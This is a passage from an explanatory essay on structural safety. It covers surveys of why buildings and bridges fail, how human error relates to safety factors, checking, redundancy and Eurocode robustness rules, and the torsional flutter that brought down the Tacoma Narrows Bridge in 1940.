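A survey by Walker comes closer to the question of margins, because it separates failures that a larger safety factor could have prevented from those it could not:

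| Main cause | Share of failures | Could a larger factor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor grasp of the loads, or of how the structure or its connections behave | 43% | no |
| Faulty erection procedure | 13% | no |
| Breach of contract requirements | 9% | no |
| Serious mistakes in calculations or drawings | 7% | no |
| Unforeseeable misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe or deterioration | 7% | no |
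| Other causes | 11% | no |
| Deficient materials or workmanship | 4% | yes |
| Inaccurate assumptions about supports, hinges and the like | 3% | yes |
| Foreseeable deterioration | 3% | yes |
| Unfavourable variation or combination of loads | 0% | yes |

Sabotage and natural catastrophes can't be gross human error that checking could reduce, although people often describe the whole 90 percent in the first six rows that way. The "no" in the last column is also too strong, since a factor of 2 would cover a small mistake such as the hanger's missing ton. The table gives stronger evidence that random variation caused few of the failures, since load variation caused none and the 4 percent for materials includes bad workmanship.

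Timber is a harder test of this view because wood varies much more from piece to piece than steel does. If random weakness were an important cause of failure in any material, it should be one in timber. Yet Frühwald, in *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, attributes only about 11 percent of failures to wood quality and production methods. Designers caused about half, and people working on the site about a quarter. The most common cause, at 41.5 percent, was poor or missing strength design.

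### How the source of the cases changes the answer

Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch collections containing 741 cases in all. The first comes from reports in Cobouw, a building industry newspaper. The second comes from ABC, a confidential scheme through which anyone in the industry could report a mistake. The third comes from the awards of an arbitration institute for construction disputes.

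| Collection | Cases | Design errors | Construction errors | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobouw newspaper | 401 | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| ABC reports | 189 | 65% | 35% | – |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 34% | 33% | 23% |

The newspaper's reports point mainly to builders' errors and the ABC reports to designers' errors, mostly because of who was reporting. Over 80 percent of the ABC reports came from structural engineers and local building control officers, who look at drawings, and many of the mistakes were caught before anything was built. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) attributed about 60 percent of errors to contractors and 40 percent to designers. But all three of the potentially most serious Irish cases were designer errors: a large curved bridge, a precast staircase in a school, and a building on concrete piles in chemically contaminated ground.

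Terwel and colleagues conclude that human error caused about 90 percent of the Dutch failures. The published percentages allow a rough check. If cases with an unknown type of error are excluded, errors account for 83 percent of the newspaper cases, 100 percent of the ABC reports and 93 percent of the arbitration awards, or about 91 percent overall. However, the ABC scheme collected only mistakes, so its 100 percent is true by definition. Without it, the share is about 86 percent. If the cases of unknown type are included for all three collections, the share with an identified error is 73 percent. The arbitration awards are also biased, because people go to arbitration to argue about who was at fault.

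These corrections do not make chance an important cause, because even 73 percent is a large majority and some of the unknown cases were surely errors too. But they mean that the difference between 75 and 90 percent should not be treated as a finding about structures.

### Error or ignorance?

Matousek and Schneider distinguished dangers that nobody knew about from those that the profession knew about but the engineer missed, a distinction Birkhofer (1981) later repeated. Only the engineer's oversight counts as human error under this view, but the surveys don't always show which kind of danger was involved.

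Whether human error explains most collapses depends largely on how error is defined. Terwel and colleagues quote one definition from the psychologist James Reason, in which an error is any occasion when a planned sequence of activities fails to achieve its intended outcome. Nearly every collapse would count under this definition, because nobody intends a structure to collapse. The engineer Dov Kaminetzky concludes that all failures are human errors, and divides them into ignorance, carelessness and greed. If ignorance counts as error, the claim that error rather than ignorance brings structures down is empty.

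The alternative is to compare the engineer with other competent engineers working at the same time and place. Terwel and colleagues use this standard to set aside a small group of cases as force majeure. In some, designers specified a stainless steel for swimming pools that practitioners did not generally know was unsuitable. In others, rain, snow, traffic or an impact produced a larger load than anyone could reasonably have expected. By the same standard, the designers of the Silver Bridge did not err by failing to foresee its cracks.

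Applying the standard is difficult after a collapse, when everybody knows which calculation mattered. Walker's largest category, a poor grasp of loads or structural behaviour, could include both an engineer who skipped a textbook check and one who met something no textbook described. Duckenfield found no new type of failure among the 32 Irish cases, and reports that contemporary structural theory can explain them all. This supports the human-error view less than it seems to, because a theory that explains a failure afterwards may not have been available to the designers. The sample was also selective. Duckenfield gathered cases over a 40-year career, partly as an expert witness, and from interviews with senior engineers, then picked those with enough technical detail and interesting lessons. Irish structures also tend to be smaller and use less innovative materials and techniques than those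 elsewhere, so they are less likely to reveal an unknown failure mechanism.

In the Netherlands, too, unusual designs account for a minority of failures, about 15 percent of the newspaper cases. But if they make up, say, 3 percent of all structures, they fail about five times as often as their share would predict. It may be that most failures come from ordinary mistakes in ordinary structures and that unknown mechanisms are still a serious danger to the few structures that go beyond experience. The longest spans are among those few, and they contribute very little to a survey dominated by houses and roofs.

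### Why the calculated probability leaves errors out

Engineers calculate a probability of failure from the random variation in loads and strengths. The result is a notional failure probability because it leaves out gross errors. Ren and colleagues point out that the partial safety factors in modern codes leave them out too.

Human errors are hard to add to the calculation. The structural engineer Andrzej Nowak distinguished four ways to do it, depending on what the error changes. A supplier who delivers weak concrete changes the distribution of a quantity already in the calculation. Other errors add a new quantity, change the formula for when the structure fails, or require a new formula for a failure mode the calculation left out. In an early model, the engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz treated errors as extra random effects. Another engineer, Bosshard, objected that errors can also make the model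 of the structure wrong. Some errors make a structure stronger, such as when a designer counts the same load twice.

Code writers can set a safety factor for steel because mills test steel constantly, but they have no comparable data on human errors. A safety factor also doesn't control how often people make mistakes or how large the mistakes are. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, a 1987 paper by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, presents some simple mathematical tools for dealing with errors and shows why errors are so difficult to treat in codes. Ellingwood has also warned that ignoring errors probably makes a structure seem safer than it is.

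One simple way to include errors is to write the total probability of collapse as

P = (1 − q) × pN + q × pE.

Here pN is the notional failure probability, q is the probability that a gross error survives into the finished structure, and pE is the probability that a structure with such an error collapses. Suppose, with invented figures, that pN is 1 in 100,000, q is 1 in 200 and pE is 1 in 50. Out of 100,000 structures, about 1 would then collapse through random variation and 10 through error. The engineer's calculation includes only pN, so it understates the probability of collapse by a factor of about 11, although every number in it is correct.

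Calculated and observed failure rates can therefore differ without either being wrong. Calculated probabilities for buildings and bridges typically lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, whereas American bridges have failed at a rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. The observed rate means little for very large or unusual structures, because there are so few of them that one collapse changes it completely. The calculated probability is still useful for comparing two designs or keeping a code consistent, but not for forecasting how many structures will fall.

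In 1983 the Danish engineer Ove Ditlevsen proposed stating the safety of a structure as a pair of numbers. For the invented structures, the pair might be the notional probability of 1 in 100,000 and the 1 in 200 chance of a surviving gross error. Keeping the numbers separate stops a guess from obscuring a well-founded calculation. It would also show a client that halving the first number does not remove the need to address the second.

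### A large share for error does not make strength useless

The same invented structures show why smaller margins in codes aren't justified just because random variation looks unimportant in the surveys.

| Change | Collapses from random variation, per 100,000 | Collapses from error, per 100,000 | Share from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Better checking removes half the errors | 1 | 5 | 83% |
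| Extra strength that helps only against random variation | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |
| Extra strength that also halves pE | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |
| Much smaller margins | 100 | 10 | 9% |

In the last row, random variation causes 91 percent of the collapses, even on the generous assumption that thinner structures withstand errors as well as before. Random failures are rare in the surveys partly because engineers have long designed against them. In the fourth row, which bears on the dispute about margins, the extra strength prevents half of the collapses from error, just as better checking does. Yet the share of collapses from error rises to 98 percent, so a survey of failures would make the extra strength look useless.

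So the surveys cannot support the strong claim of another engineer, D. E. Allen, whom Ren and colleagues quote as calling safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Testing it requires knowing pE, the chance that a structure with a serious error collapses, and how pE changes with extra strength.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pE is fairly low. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected 275 errors from consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. About three-quarters came to light because the structure showed distress such as cracking, leaking, settling or bending (172 cases) or collapsed (39 cases). In the Netherlands, a rough estimate puts the number of building mistakes at 20,000 a year, while the newspaper collection averages about 24 cases a year. Even if the estimate is well off and many failures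 never reached the newspaper, most mistakes evidently do not end in a serious failure. Some were too small to matter, people caught others in time, and in some cases spare strength must have compensated for the error.

Terwel and colleagues found reports of 43 deaths from structural failures in 17 years, 38 of them during construction or rebuilding. Only three of the dead were residents at home, which for a population of about 16 million is a risk of roughly 1 in 90 million a year. Dutch engineers assume a limit of 1 in 100,000 for existing buildings. One collapse that killed 100 people in their homes would have raised this risk more than thirtyfold but left it below the limit.

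Terwel (2014), in *Structural Safety*, calls it an apparent paradox that the risk is acceptable even though the calculation leaves out the main cause of failure. This is partly because real structures are often stronger than the calculations suggest. Loads can move to other parts, materials are usually better than the design assumes, and concrete tends to get stronger with age. Warnings also help, as at the Bos en Lommerplein in Amsterdam, where the authorities evacuated the surrounding shops, homes and offices after large cracks appeared in a concrete deck. Investigators then found serious flaws in the deck and a neighbouring building, which engineers fixed, and the damage was only financial. This is good evidence for Hansson's side, and it comes from researchers who hold that human error is the main problem.

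### What checking can catch

Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective checks could have prevented many of their failures. The ABC reports show that people do find serious mistakes early. They found 27 percent during design and 50 percent during construction, and 84 percent of the cases involved no damage. In the newspaper collection, 67 percent were found only once the structure was in use. The comparison does not measure how well checking works, because a reporting scheme for mistakes receives the ones somebody has found. Measuring that would require knowing how many mistakes the checkers missed.

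Herbert Kupfer and Rackwitz proposed a model in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. If ten hours of checking find half the errors in a design, the next ten find half of those that remain, and after 30 hours one error in eight is left. The first hours therefore find the most errors, so cutting checking from ten hours to none leaves far more additional errors undetected than cutting it from 30 to 20.

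The simplest such model assumes that more time would eventually reveal any error. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors are ones the checker would have made too, perhaps because both engineers learned the same faulty rule. After 30 hours, about 21 percent of the errors remain instead of 12.5 percent, and the figure never falls below 10 percent, however long the checker continues. Someone with a different background or method might find some of these shared errors. But no checker will find a danger that the whole profession is unaware of, so checking has the same weakness as a safety factor calculated from the known failure modes.

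Errors sometimes produce physical signs before the damage reaches its full extent, as happened in at least 168 of the 401 newspaper cases. Terwel and colleagues point out that cracks and bending are often normal behaviour, so an inspector has to know which ones matter. In Maastricht, people saw the cracks in time and added a support, but they did not find out why the concrete was cracking.

### Errors that belong to an organisation

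In 2011, part of the roof of the FC Twente football stadium fell during construction, killing two people and injuring nine. Workers had started the finishing structure before the main steel frame was complete and stable. Essential connecting bars were missing, someone had removed temporary bracing to make room for safety nets, and the unfinished roof was already carrying stacked roof sheets and a video screen. The collapse could be classified simply as a construction error.

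The Dutch Safety Board looked beyond the worker's mistake and found that the schedule was tight and responsibilities were unclear. The same contractors had successfully built an earlier extension in 2008, so they trusted each other too much and checked less. A more careful worker might have left the bracing in place, but the next tight schedule would have led to a different mistake. Like the longer spans Sibly and Walker studied, the stadium shows how an earlier success can weaken precautions on the next job.

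Ren and colleagues think construction investigators usually stop too early, once they have found a "design error" or a "construction error", so they are not surprised that studies blame human error for 60 to 90 percent of failures. They prefer the approach used in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators treat an error as a symptom and ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. The project may have set aside too little money for checking the design, for example. Finding such causes changes the remedy more than the statistics. A firm can train or replace a careless engineer, but if the cause is the budget, a new engineer will be in the same position.

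Showing which organisational conditions matter is much harder, because investigators look for tight schedules and poor communication mainly on projects that failed, and successful projects may have had plenty of both. Terwel tried to address this by asking Dutch professionals, in a national survey, to compare a project that had gone well for structural safety with one that had gone less well. Six factors stood out: communication and collaboration, risk management, control, allocation of responsibilities, safety culture, and knowledge sharing. People who know that a project went badly may remember its communication as worse than it was, so these factors are good candidates for causes but are not proven.

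Terwel found that earlier Dutch publications had already recommended many of the measures that would improve these factors, but that the industry had not properly carried them out. Hochschule Campus Wien's *Error Management in the Construction Industry*, an Austrian research project that began in May 2026, starts from a similar complaint that the industry has no standard procedure for handling errors, and that in many firms people frown on anyone who even mentions one. Construction workers are good at quick fixes and often see themselves as firefighters.

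## The view that a structure should survive the loss of any one part

Supporters of this view plan for damage that nobody prevented or foresaw. They want structures to be robust, meaning that local damage does not cause disproportionate collapse. A common way to achieve this is redundancy, which means providing another path for the load if one part fails.

The idea entered building rules after the collapse at Ronan Point, a 22-storey London block made of large concrete panels with no separate frame. According to London Museum's *Built to fail*, the block was barely two months old when gas exploded on the 18th floor on 16 May 1968, and five people died. The explosion blew out part of a load-bearing wall, and the whole south-east corner fell. The housing minister told Parliament that the inquiry had blamed the design, not the workmanship, and that the block had been certified as complying with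 the by-laws (Hansard, 1968). Building's *What went wrong and why* reports that the inquiry found most engineers developing tall blocks of this kind had not considered progressive collapse, in which one failure sets off the next.

### From hazard to collapse

Beck, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-based Design of Regular Plane Frames Subject to Damage by Abnormal Events*, use a standard equation that breaks such a disaster into three steps. In simplified form, for each hazard,

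annual risk of collapse = h × d × c.

Here h is the annual rate of the hazard, d is the probability that it destroys a part, and c is the probability that the structure collapses once that part is gone. The total risk is the sum over all hazards.

After Ronan Point, local authorities cut off the gas to blocks that seemed vulnerable, which lowered the chance of a gas explosion but did nothing about fire or wind. A stronger wall is less likely to be damaged, but designers need to know what it must resist. The inquiry also recommended steel ties at the joints and a layout that let loads take another route. These measures lower the chance that local damage leads to a wider collapse.

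Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gas explosion happens once in 1,000 years and destroys a wall panel 1 time in 10, and that losing the panel brings down the building 1 time in 2. The annual risk of collapse is then 1 in 20,000. A layout that lowers the chance of collapse after losing the panel to 1 in 100 reduces the annual risk to 1 in a million. Suppose also that an undiscovered kind of corrosion destroys the same panel once in 5,000 years. The new layout cuts that risk fiftyfold too, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500,000, even though nobody knows that the corrosion exists.

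Spare strength can also lower d for some unlisted hazards, as Hansson argues, but designers cannot calculate by how much without naming the hazard. They can estimate c by removing the panel from their model of the building and checking what happens. The estimate is approximate because c can depend on the hazard. For instance, a fire that destroys one column may also have weakened its neighbours.

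### One rate for everything left out

Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems*, put abnormal loads, unexpected failure modes and gross errors into a single hazard rate, λ. This is the rate at which any given part is lost, whatever the reason. Their structure is a set of n parallel parts that share a load equally, like several hangers holding up one platform. Inspectors visit every t years and repair any loss they find, so a loss lasts t/2 years on average. The annual rate of collapse after a loss is then

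s × nλ × (t/2) × p,

where s is the number of heavy loads a year and p is the probability that one of them breaks the remaining parts.

For an invented example, take four hangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost in a year, and one heavy load a year. The load has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking all four hangers when they are intact, and a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the remaining three. With inspections every two years, the rate of collapse after a loss is

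1 × 0.004 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000 a year.

The table compares this with a single thick hanger that is as strong as the four together and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost. If it is lost, the platform falls at once.

| Design | Annual risk while intact | Annual risk from losing a hanger | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hanger | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
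| One stronger hanger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Four hangers, no inspections | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Four hangers, inspected every two years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.25% |
| Four hangers, inspected every year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.15% |

The second row assumes that the extra strength does not make the hanger less likely to be lost, though in practice it might, for the reasons Hansson's side gives. In the third row, a loss is four times as likely with four hangers as with one, and if nobody repairs it, the platform hangs from three for an average of 25 years. Redundancy mainly gives people time to find the damage, and in this case nobody inspects the hangers.

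Beck and colleagues searched for the cheapest combination of parts and inspections. A higher λ called for more inspections, along with more parts if the parts were brittle and fewer if they were ductile. They tried values of λ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 a year, which they assumed rather than measured. The model can still show how a design would perform if the rate were higher than its designers hoped.

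### What the codes require

The Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design, have long covered damage from causes that designers cannot list. *Steel Buildings in Europe* quotes the original requirement that explosions, impacts and "the consequences of human errors" should not damage a structure out of proportion to the cause. The replacement, CEN's *Eurocode* (2023), puts more emphasis on the damage and less on the cause. In a presentation, the engineer Molkens quotes the new clause, which concerns "unforeseen adverse events, such as the failure or collapse of a structural member".

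CEN's *Eurocode 1* (2006) sets out the detailed rules for buildings. A newer edition exists, but BSI, the British standards body, will not withdraw the 2006 one until March 2028. The rules call for designers to limit the effects of a local failure from "an unspecified cause", and the method depends on the building. A house of up to four storeys needs nothing beyond the ordinary rules. For a block of flats with five to 15 storeys, designers can tie the floors, walls and columns together. Alternatively, they can recalculate the structure without each supporting column, one at a time in each storey, and do the same for beams that support columns and for sections of load-bearing wall.

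After each removal, the building must remain stable. The recommended limit on the damage is 15 percent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, in each of two adjacent storeys. If losing a column would cause more damage than that, designers must treat it as a key element, able to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre (about 3.5 metric tons on each square metre) from any direction. Taller blocks like Ronan Point need a systematic risk assessment that includes unforeseeable hazards.

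The damaged building does not have to be as safe as the intact one, because it has to stand only long enough for people to escape and rescuers to work. Under the American rules that Beck and colleagues apply to their frame, designers multiply the live load by 0.5 instead of the usual 1.6 when they check a structure with a part removed. If the dead and live loads are equal, the damaged frame has to carry about 60 percent of the normal design load.

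Most buildings do not get a special analysis. *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Eurocodes assume ordinary compliance makes most structures robust enough. It adds that errors and negligence can never be fully excluded, and that robustness can limit the consequences. The fourth view therefore complements the third, since it protects against some of the errors that checkers miss.

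### Parts with the same defect

Four hangers give much less protection if they came from the same bad batch of steel, or if one engineer made the same mistake in all four connections. When several parts fail for one reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If 1 in 20 of the losses in the example came from a shared defect that destroyed all four hangers at once, the risk over 50 years would rise from 0.25 percent to about 1.2 percent, even with inspections every two years. Adding a fifth hanger from the same batch would barely reduce this risk.

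The model of Beck and colleagues allows the strengths of the parts to be correlated, so that if one is weak the others tend to be weak too, but the hazard removes only one part at a time.

Designers can respond by making the parts differ, for example by buying steel from two suppliers, or by using two kinds of connection and having different engineers check them. Sweden's nuclear waste plan does this by using both copper and clay. But designers have to guess which differences matter. Two suppliers don't help if the specification they both follow is wrong. Still, 1.2 percent is well below the 4.9 percent for a single hanger, so a shared defect weakens the case for redundancy but doesn't remove it.

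### When connections spread the collapse

Ties can also pull down parts that would otherwise have stood. In 1992, a temporary pier failed under the Haengju Bridge in Seoul during construction. Andre and colleagues describe how continuous steel tendons in the deck linked the spans, and the collapse spread through ten adjacent spans. When a ship hit the Tasman Bridge in Australia in 1975, the tendons did not run from span to span, and only the spans nearest the impact fell. Joints between sections of the Pentagon similarly helped confine the damage when an aircraft hit it in 2001.

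These cases are a reason not to tie everything together, but a designer can still plan for the loss of a part by connecting the parts within each section and separating the sections from one another. It is hard to decide how much initial damage to expect. Strong connections may let neighbouring columns hold up the floor if one column fails, but if a whole bay fails, the same connections may pull down the next one.

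An alternative load path can also be too weak. The Nanfang'ao Bridge in Taiwan, a steel arch with its deck hanging from cables, collapsed in 2019 after a single cable failed and the load moved to others, which failed in turn. Andre and colleagues use the case to show that redundancy and robustness are different. Losing a part suddenly puts more demand on the remaining parts, because a load applied suddenly can have up to twice the effect of the same load applied slowly. Beck and colleagues use a factor of 2 for this effect in the columns of their frame.

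### What else the money could buy

Redundancy costs money that an owner could spend on inspection or other precautions. Beck and colleagues found that, for an eight-storey frame to bridge the gap left by a missing column, the beams of the bottom two floors had to be about twice as strong and the columns there 23 percent stronger. Strengthening the two floors raised the total construction cost by 13 percent.

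Whether the strengthening is worthwhile depends on how likely the initial damage is. If a collapse costs 20 times as much as the building, and the strengthening turns certain collapse after a column loss into certain survival, the break-even probability is 0.13/20, or 0.65 percent over 50 years (about 1 in 7,700 a year). In their main example, Beck and colleagues assume a much higher probability of damage, 10 percent over 50 years (about 1 in 475 a year). An owner who expects damage far less often than the break-even rate would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

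Redundancy and inspection are partly complementary. In the 2025 model, an inspection costs 100 units plus 10 for each part, and a collapse costs 100,000. For the four hangers, 25 inspections over 50 years would cost 3,500 units and reduce the expected cost of collapse by about 4,700. Inspecting every year would cost another 3,500 and reduce the expected cost of collapse by only about 100 more. For the single hanger, inspections of this kind save nothing, because they find only parts that have already failed. An inspector who could spot a crack before the hanger broke would lower λ, but the model leaves out this possibility.

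JCSS's *The Robustness Requirement*, an annex to model rules for probabilistic design, raises a stronger objection. For conventional structures, it favours measures against particular dangers, such as sprinklers for fire, barriers for collisions and quality assurance for errors, because they reduce risk most economically. It recommends checking whether a structure survives the removal of a part when the structure is unconventional, because designers are then more likely to have missed a cause of failure.

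### Failures with no missing part

The removal check assumes that the damage is local. In Oklahoma City in 1995, a truck bomb destroyed three main columns of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building. They supported a large beam that carried the columns above, and almost half the building collapsed. Andre and colleagues report that, according to records, the building was extremely well designed and detailed. A check that removes one column at a time does not establish whether a building can survive the loss of three.

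Checking a bridge with one member removed shows where the load goes after a local failure. It does not show whether the assumed load is correct or whether the entire deck will move in the wind. The footbridges in Paris and London swayed with every member in place. If designers underestimate the weight of a whole bridge, they will probably use the same wrong weight when they check it with a member removed, so both calculations will be too optimistic.

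Supporters can reply that robustness means more than passing the one-member test. Björnsson began his doctoral research on bridge robustness but came to distrust attempts to measure it the way engineers measure stress in a beam. He thinks any absolute measure becomes meaningless when the uncertainties are so large, and he prefers to investigate the risks to each bridge separately. Such an investigation could consider motion of the whole deck, for example, but only if somebody thought to include it.

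## Was the mechanism unknown? The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, treated wind as a steady sideways push. According to *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018), they designed the bridge for winds of 120 miles an hour. It fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the sideways push that day was about an eighth of what the designers had allowed for. This gave the bridge a safety factor of about 8 against that load, without counting any reserve in the steel.

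### Less steel, by calculation

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables and is stiffened by a truss or girder along each edge. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first proposed a conventional $11 million bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. The federal agency paying for much of the bridge apparently wanted something cheaper. The state hired Leon Moisseiff, a leading authority on suspension bridges, whose design cost about $6.4 million to build.

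*Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) describes how Moisseiff saved the money. He used deflection theory, in which the cables and the deck carry the load together. A cable that already holds a lot of weight is hard to pull out of shape, so the deck of a long span needs little stiffness. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, lengthened the main span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet and set the cables 39 feet apart. The span was 350 times the depth of the girders and 72 times the width of the deck. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the ratios were 168 and 47, and the main span was about 3.5 times as heavy.

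Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but wrote that they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They thought the deck could be made narrower until its sideways movement frightened drivers, with no other limit, and that the span could safely be longer. They pointed to the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had no stiffening truss. Another reviewer disliked the narrow deck and suggested widening it, but thought the design was probably sound. In the passages Griggs quotes, none of them asks whether the wind could make the deck oscillate.

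### Four months of bouncing

The deck began to move in the wind while workers were still building it. After the bridge opened in July 1940, waves ran along the roadway, and drivers saw the cars ahead sink out of sight. Cheruku reports that the deck sometimes moved 4 feet in winds of only 3 or 4 miles an hour but at other times stayed still in winds of up to 35.

Eldridge told a newspaper that the motion was not dangerous. The centre span could already rise and fall 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so the design allowed for a 4-foot bounce "with a large factor of safety". This was reasonable for vertical motion, and federal investigators later found no evidence that months of bouncing had damaged the structure, but the safety factor did not apply to twisting.

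The bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a solution. He tested a 54-foot model of the bridge and an 8-foot model of a section of its deck. Meanwhile, engineers fitted hydraulic buffers, diagonal ties between the cables and the deck at mid-span, and cables that tied the side spans to the ground. One of the tie-down cables snapped on 1 November. According to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering*, Farquharson's team finished its tests the next day and found that a side wind could twist the deck. The team suggested cutting holes in the girders or fitting deflectors to guide the wind around them, and expected that enough deflectors could be installed within ten days to make the bridge safe.

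The bridge fell five days later. That morning the deck was rising and falling about 37 times a minute, while eight or nine points along the span stayed still. Shortly after 10 o'clock the deck suddenly began to twist. The two halves of the span tilted in opposite directions, by up to 45 degrees, while the middle stayed nearly level. Around the same time, a metal band that fixed the mid-span ties to the north cable slipped. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway dropped into the water, and most of the rest of the centre span followed within minutes. No people died, but a dog in an abandoned car did.

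Farquharson timed the twisting with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, confirmed the rate by counting frames of the original film. The familiar video copies show the twisting 50 percent too fast.

### How a steady wind feeds a twist

Engineers call this kind of motion torsional flutter. The cross-section of the deck was shaped like a squat letter H, with the roadway as the crossbar between two solid girders, and this shape made the flutter possible. In a simplified account based on Larsen (2000), in *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, it works like this:

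1. The wind hits the girder on the upwind side and has to pass over and under it. Swirls of low-pressure air, called vortices, form behind the girder. While the deck is level and still, the swirls above and below roughly balance.
2. Some small disturbance tilts the deck so that its upwind edge is rising. A larger swirl then forms on top, and its low pressure draws that edge further up.
3. The deck resists twisting, much as a spring does, and swings back. By then the swirl has drifted past the centre line, so it lifts the downwind edge, which is now the one rising.
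4. The upwind edge drops below level, a larger swirl forms underneath, and the same thing happens upside down.

The air therefore keeps pushing the deck in the direction it is already moving, and each push makes the next swing larger. The timing of the pushes depends on the wind speed. Larsen's swirls drift at about a quarter of the speed of the wind, which on 7 November was about 18 metres a second. A swirl therefore crossed the 12-metre deck in a little under three seconds, roughly half of a five-second cycle, which is close to the ideal timing for adding energy to the twist. In a wind half as strong, the crossing would take about a whole cycle and the swirl would add no energy overall. In an even weaker wind, it would slow the deck down.

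Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, found direct evidence in the film, which shows a large swirl carrying dust from the breaking concrete across the deck. They found that Larsen's account works well near the critical wind speed but not in much stronger winds, because the swirl grows behind the girder before it starts to drift. Their model adds that growth.

### The equation has no term for strength

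MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a teaching note on differential equations, puts the same feedback into an equation. Let θ be the angle by which a section of deck tilts, θ′ the speed at which the angle is changing, and θ″ its acceleration. Leaving out a small term, the equation is

θ″ + bθ′ + ω²θ = aθ′.

Here b is the structure's own damping, which drains energy from the motion, and ω² is the deck's stiffness against twisting divided by its rotational inertia. The right-hand side is the effect of the wind, which depends on how fast the deck is twisting. Moving it to the left gives

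θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0.

The total damping is b − a. The size of the swings is proportional to e^(kt), where t is time and k = (a − b)/2. In a light wind, a is negative, so the air helps damp the swings. As the wind gets stronger, a rises. Once a exceeds b, the total damping is negative and the swings grow exponentially.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.02 per second and a is 0.04 per second. Then k is 0.01 per second, and the twist doubles about every 69 seconds. If one deck breaks at a tilt of 20 degrees and a stronger one breaks at 40, the stronger deck lasts about 69 seconds longer.

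The real bridge's twisting grew more slowly at large angles, which is why it could go on for about an hour before the bridge fell. A much stronger deck might therefore have outlasted the storm, but whether the twisting starts to grow depends on stiffness, not strength. In Larsen's account, the critical wind speed is about four times the product of the deck's width and its natural twisting frequency. Making the deck four times as stiff against twisting, at the same mass, would double that frequency and so double the critical speed. Mass and shape also matter, because the same air forces have less effect on a heavier deck and the deck's shape determines how the swirls form.

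One of Farquharson's proposed cures was to cut holes in the girders. Green and Unruh report that in Larsen's simulations, the holes raised the critical wind speed several-fold. A designer who wanted more margin against the calculated loads would hardly have considered this cure, because it removes steel.

### Why the textbooks were wrong about resonance

The wind was not gusting in the rhythm needed for resonance, which physics textbooks gave for decades as the cause of the collapse. Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes in time with an object's natural rhythm, as when somebody pushes a child on a swing. To cause it here, something in the wind would have had to push the bridge about once every five seconds. Olson and colleagues trace the resonance explanation to a newspaper article two days after the collapse.

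In a better version of the theory, the force comes from the swirls of air that a deck sheds even when it is still. But in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, the deck would have shed them about once a second, five times too fast to match its motion. The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan made this objection in 1991. According to *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, they held that forced resonance and self-excitation differ both physically and mathematically. According to Internet Scout, they accepted that "resonance" could fit in a loose sense if the rhythm came from the deck's own motion.

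Resonance probably explains the earlier bouncing. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the bridge and the air around it in three dimensions. The frequency of the swirls in the air matched one of the deck's natural vertical frequencies, and the bouncing grew and then levelled off. The twisting kept growing, even when they prevented all vertical motion, but it stopped growing when they removed the wind partway through.

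These results count against a rival theory from the mathematicians Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola, that a large enough bounce can turn into a twist without any force from the air. They put the threshold at about 82 million joules of bouncing energy, but in the simulation the twist was already growing strongly at about 1 percent of that. But the simulation leaves out the structure's damping, and its air is far more viscous than real air. Song and colleagues give good reasons to think that the extra viscosity matters little for a deck with such sharp edges.

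In the simulation, flutter starts at a wind speed of 8 to 9 metres a second (about 18 to 20 miles an hour), but the real bridge had met stronger winds without twisting. Damping in the real structure would have somewhat raised the wind speed needed for flutter. The mid-span ties may also have held back the twisting until the cable band slipped, which would fit the federal investigators' view that the slip probably started it. Cheruku considers the sudden change to twisting still poorly understood.

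Resonance of this kind occurs only within a range of wind speeds and tends to level off, so people who had watched the deck bounce for four months had some reason to think it would continue harmlessly. Flutter, however, gets worse as the wind rises above the critical speed, so their experience of the bouncing was a poor guide to the twisting.

### Unknown, or forgotten?

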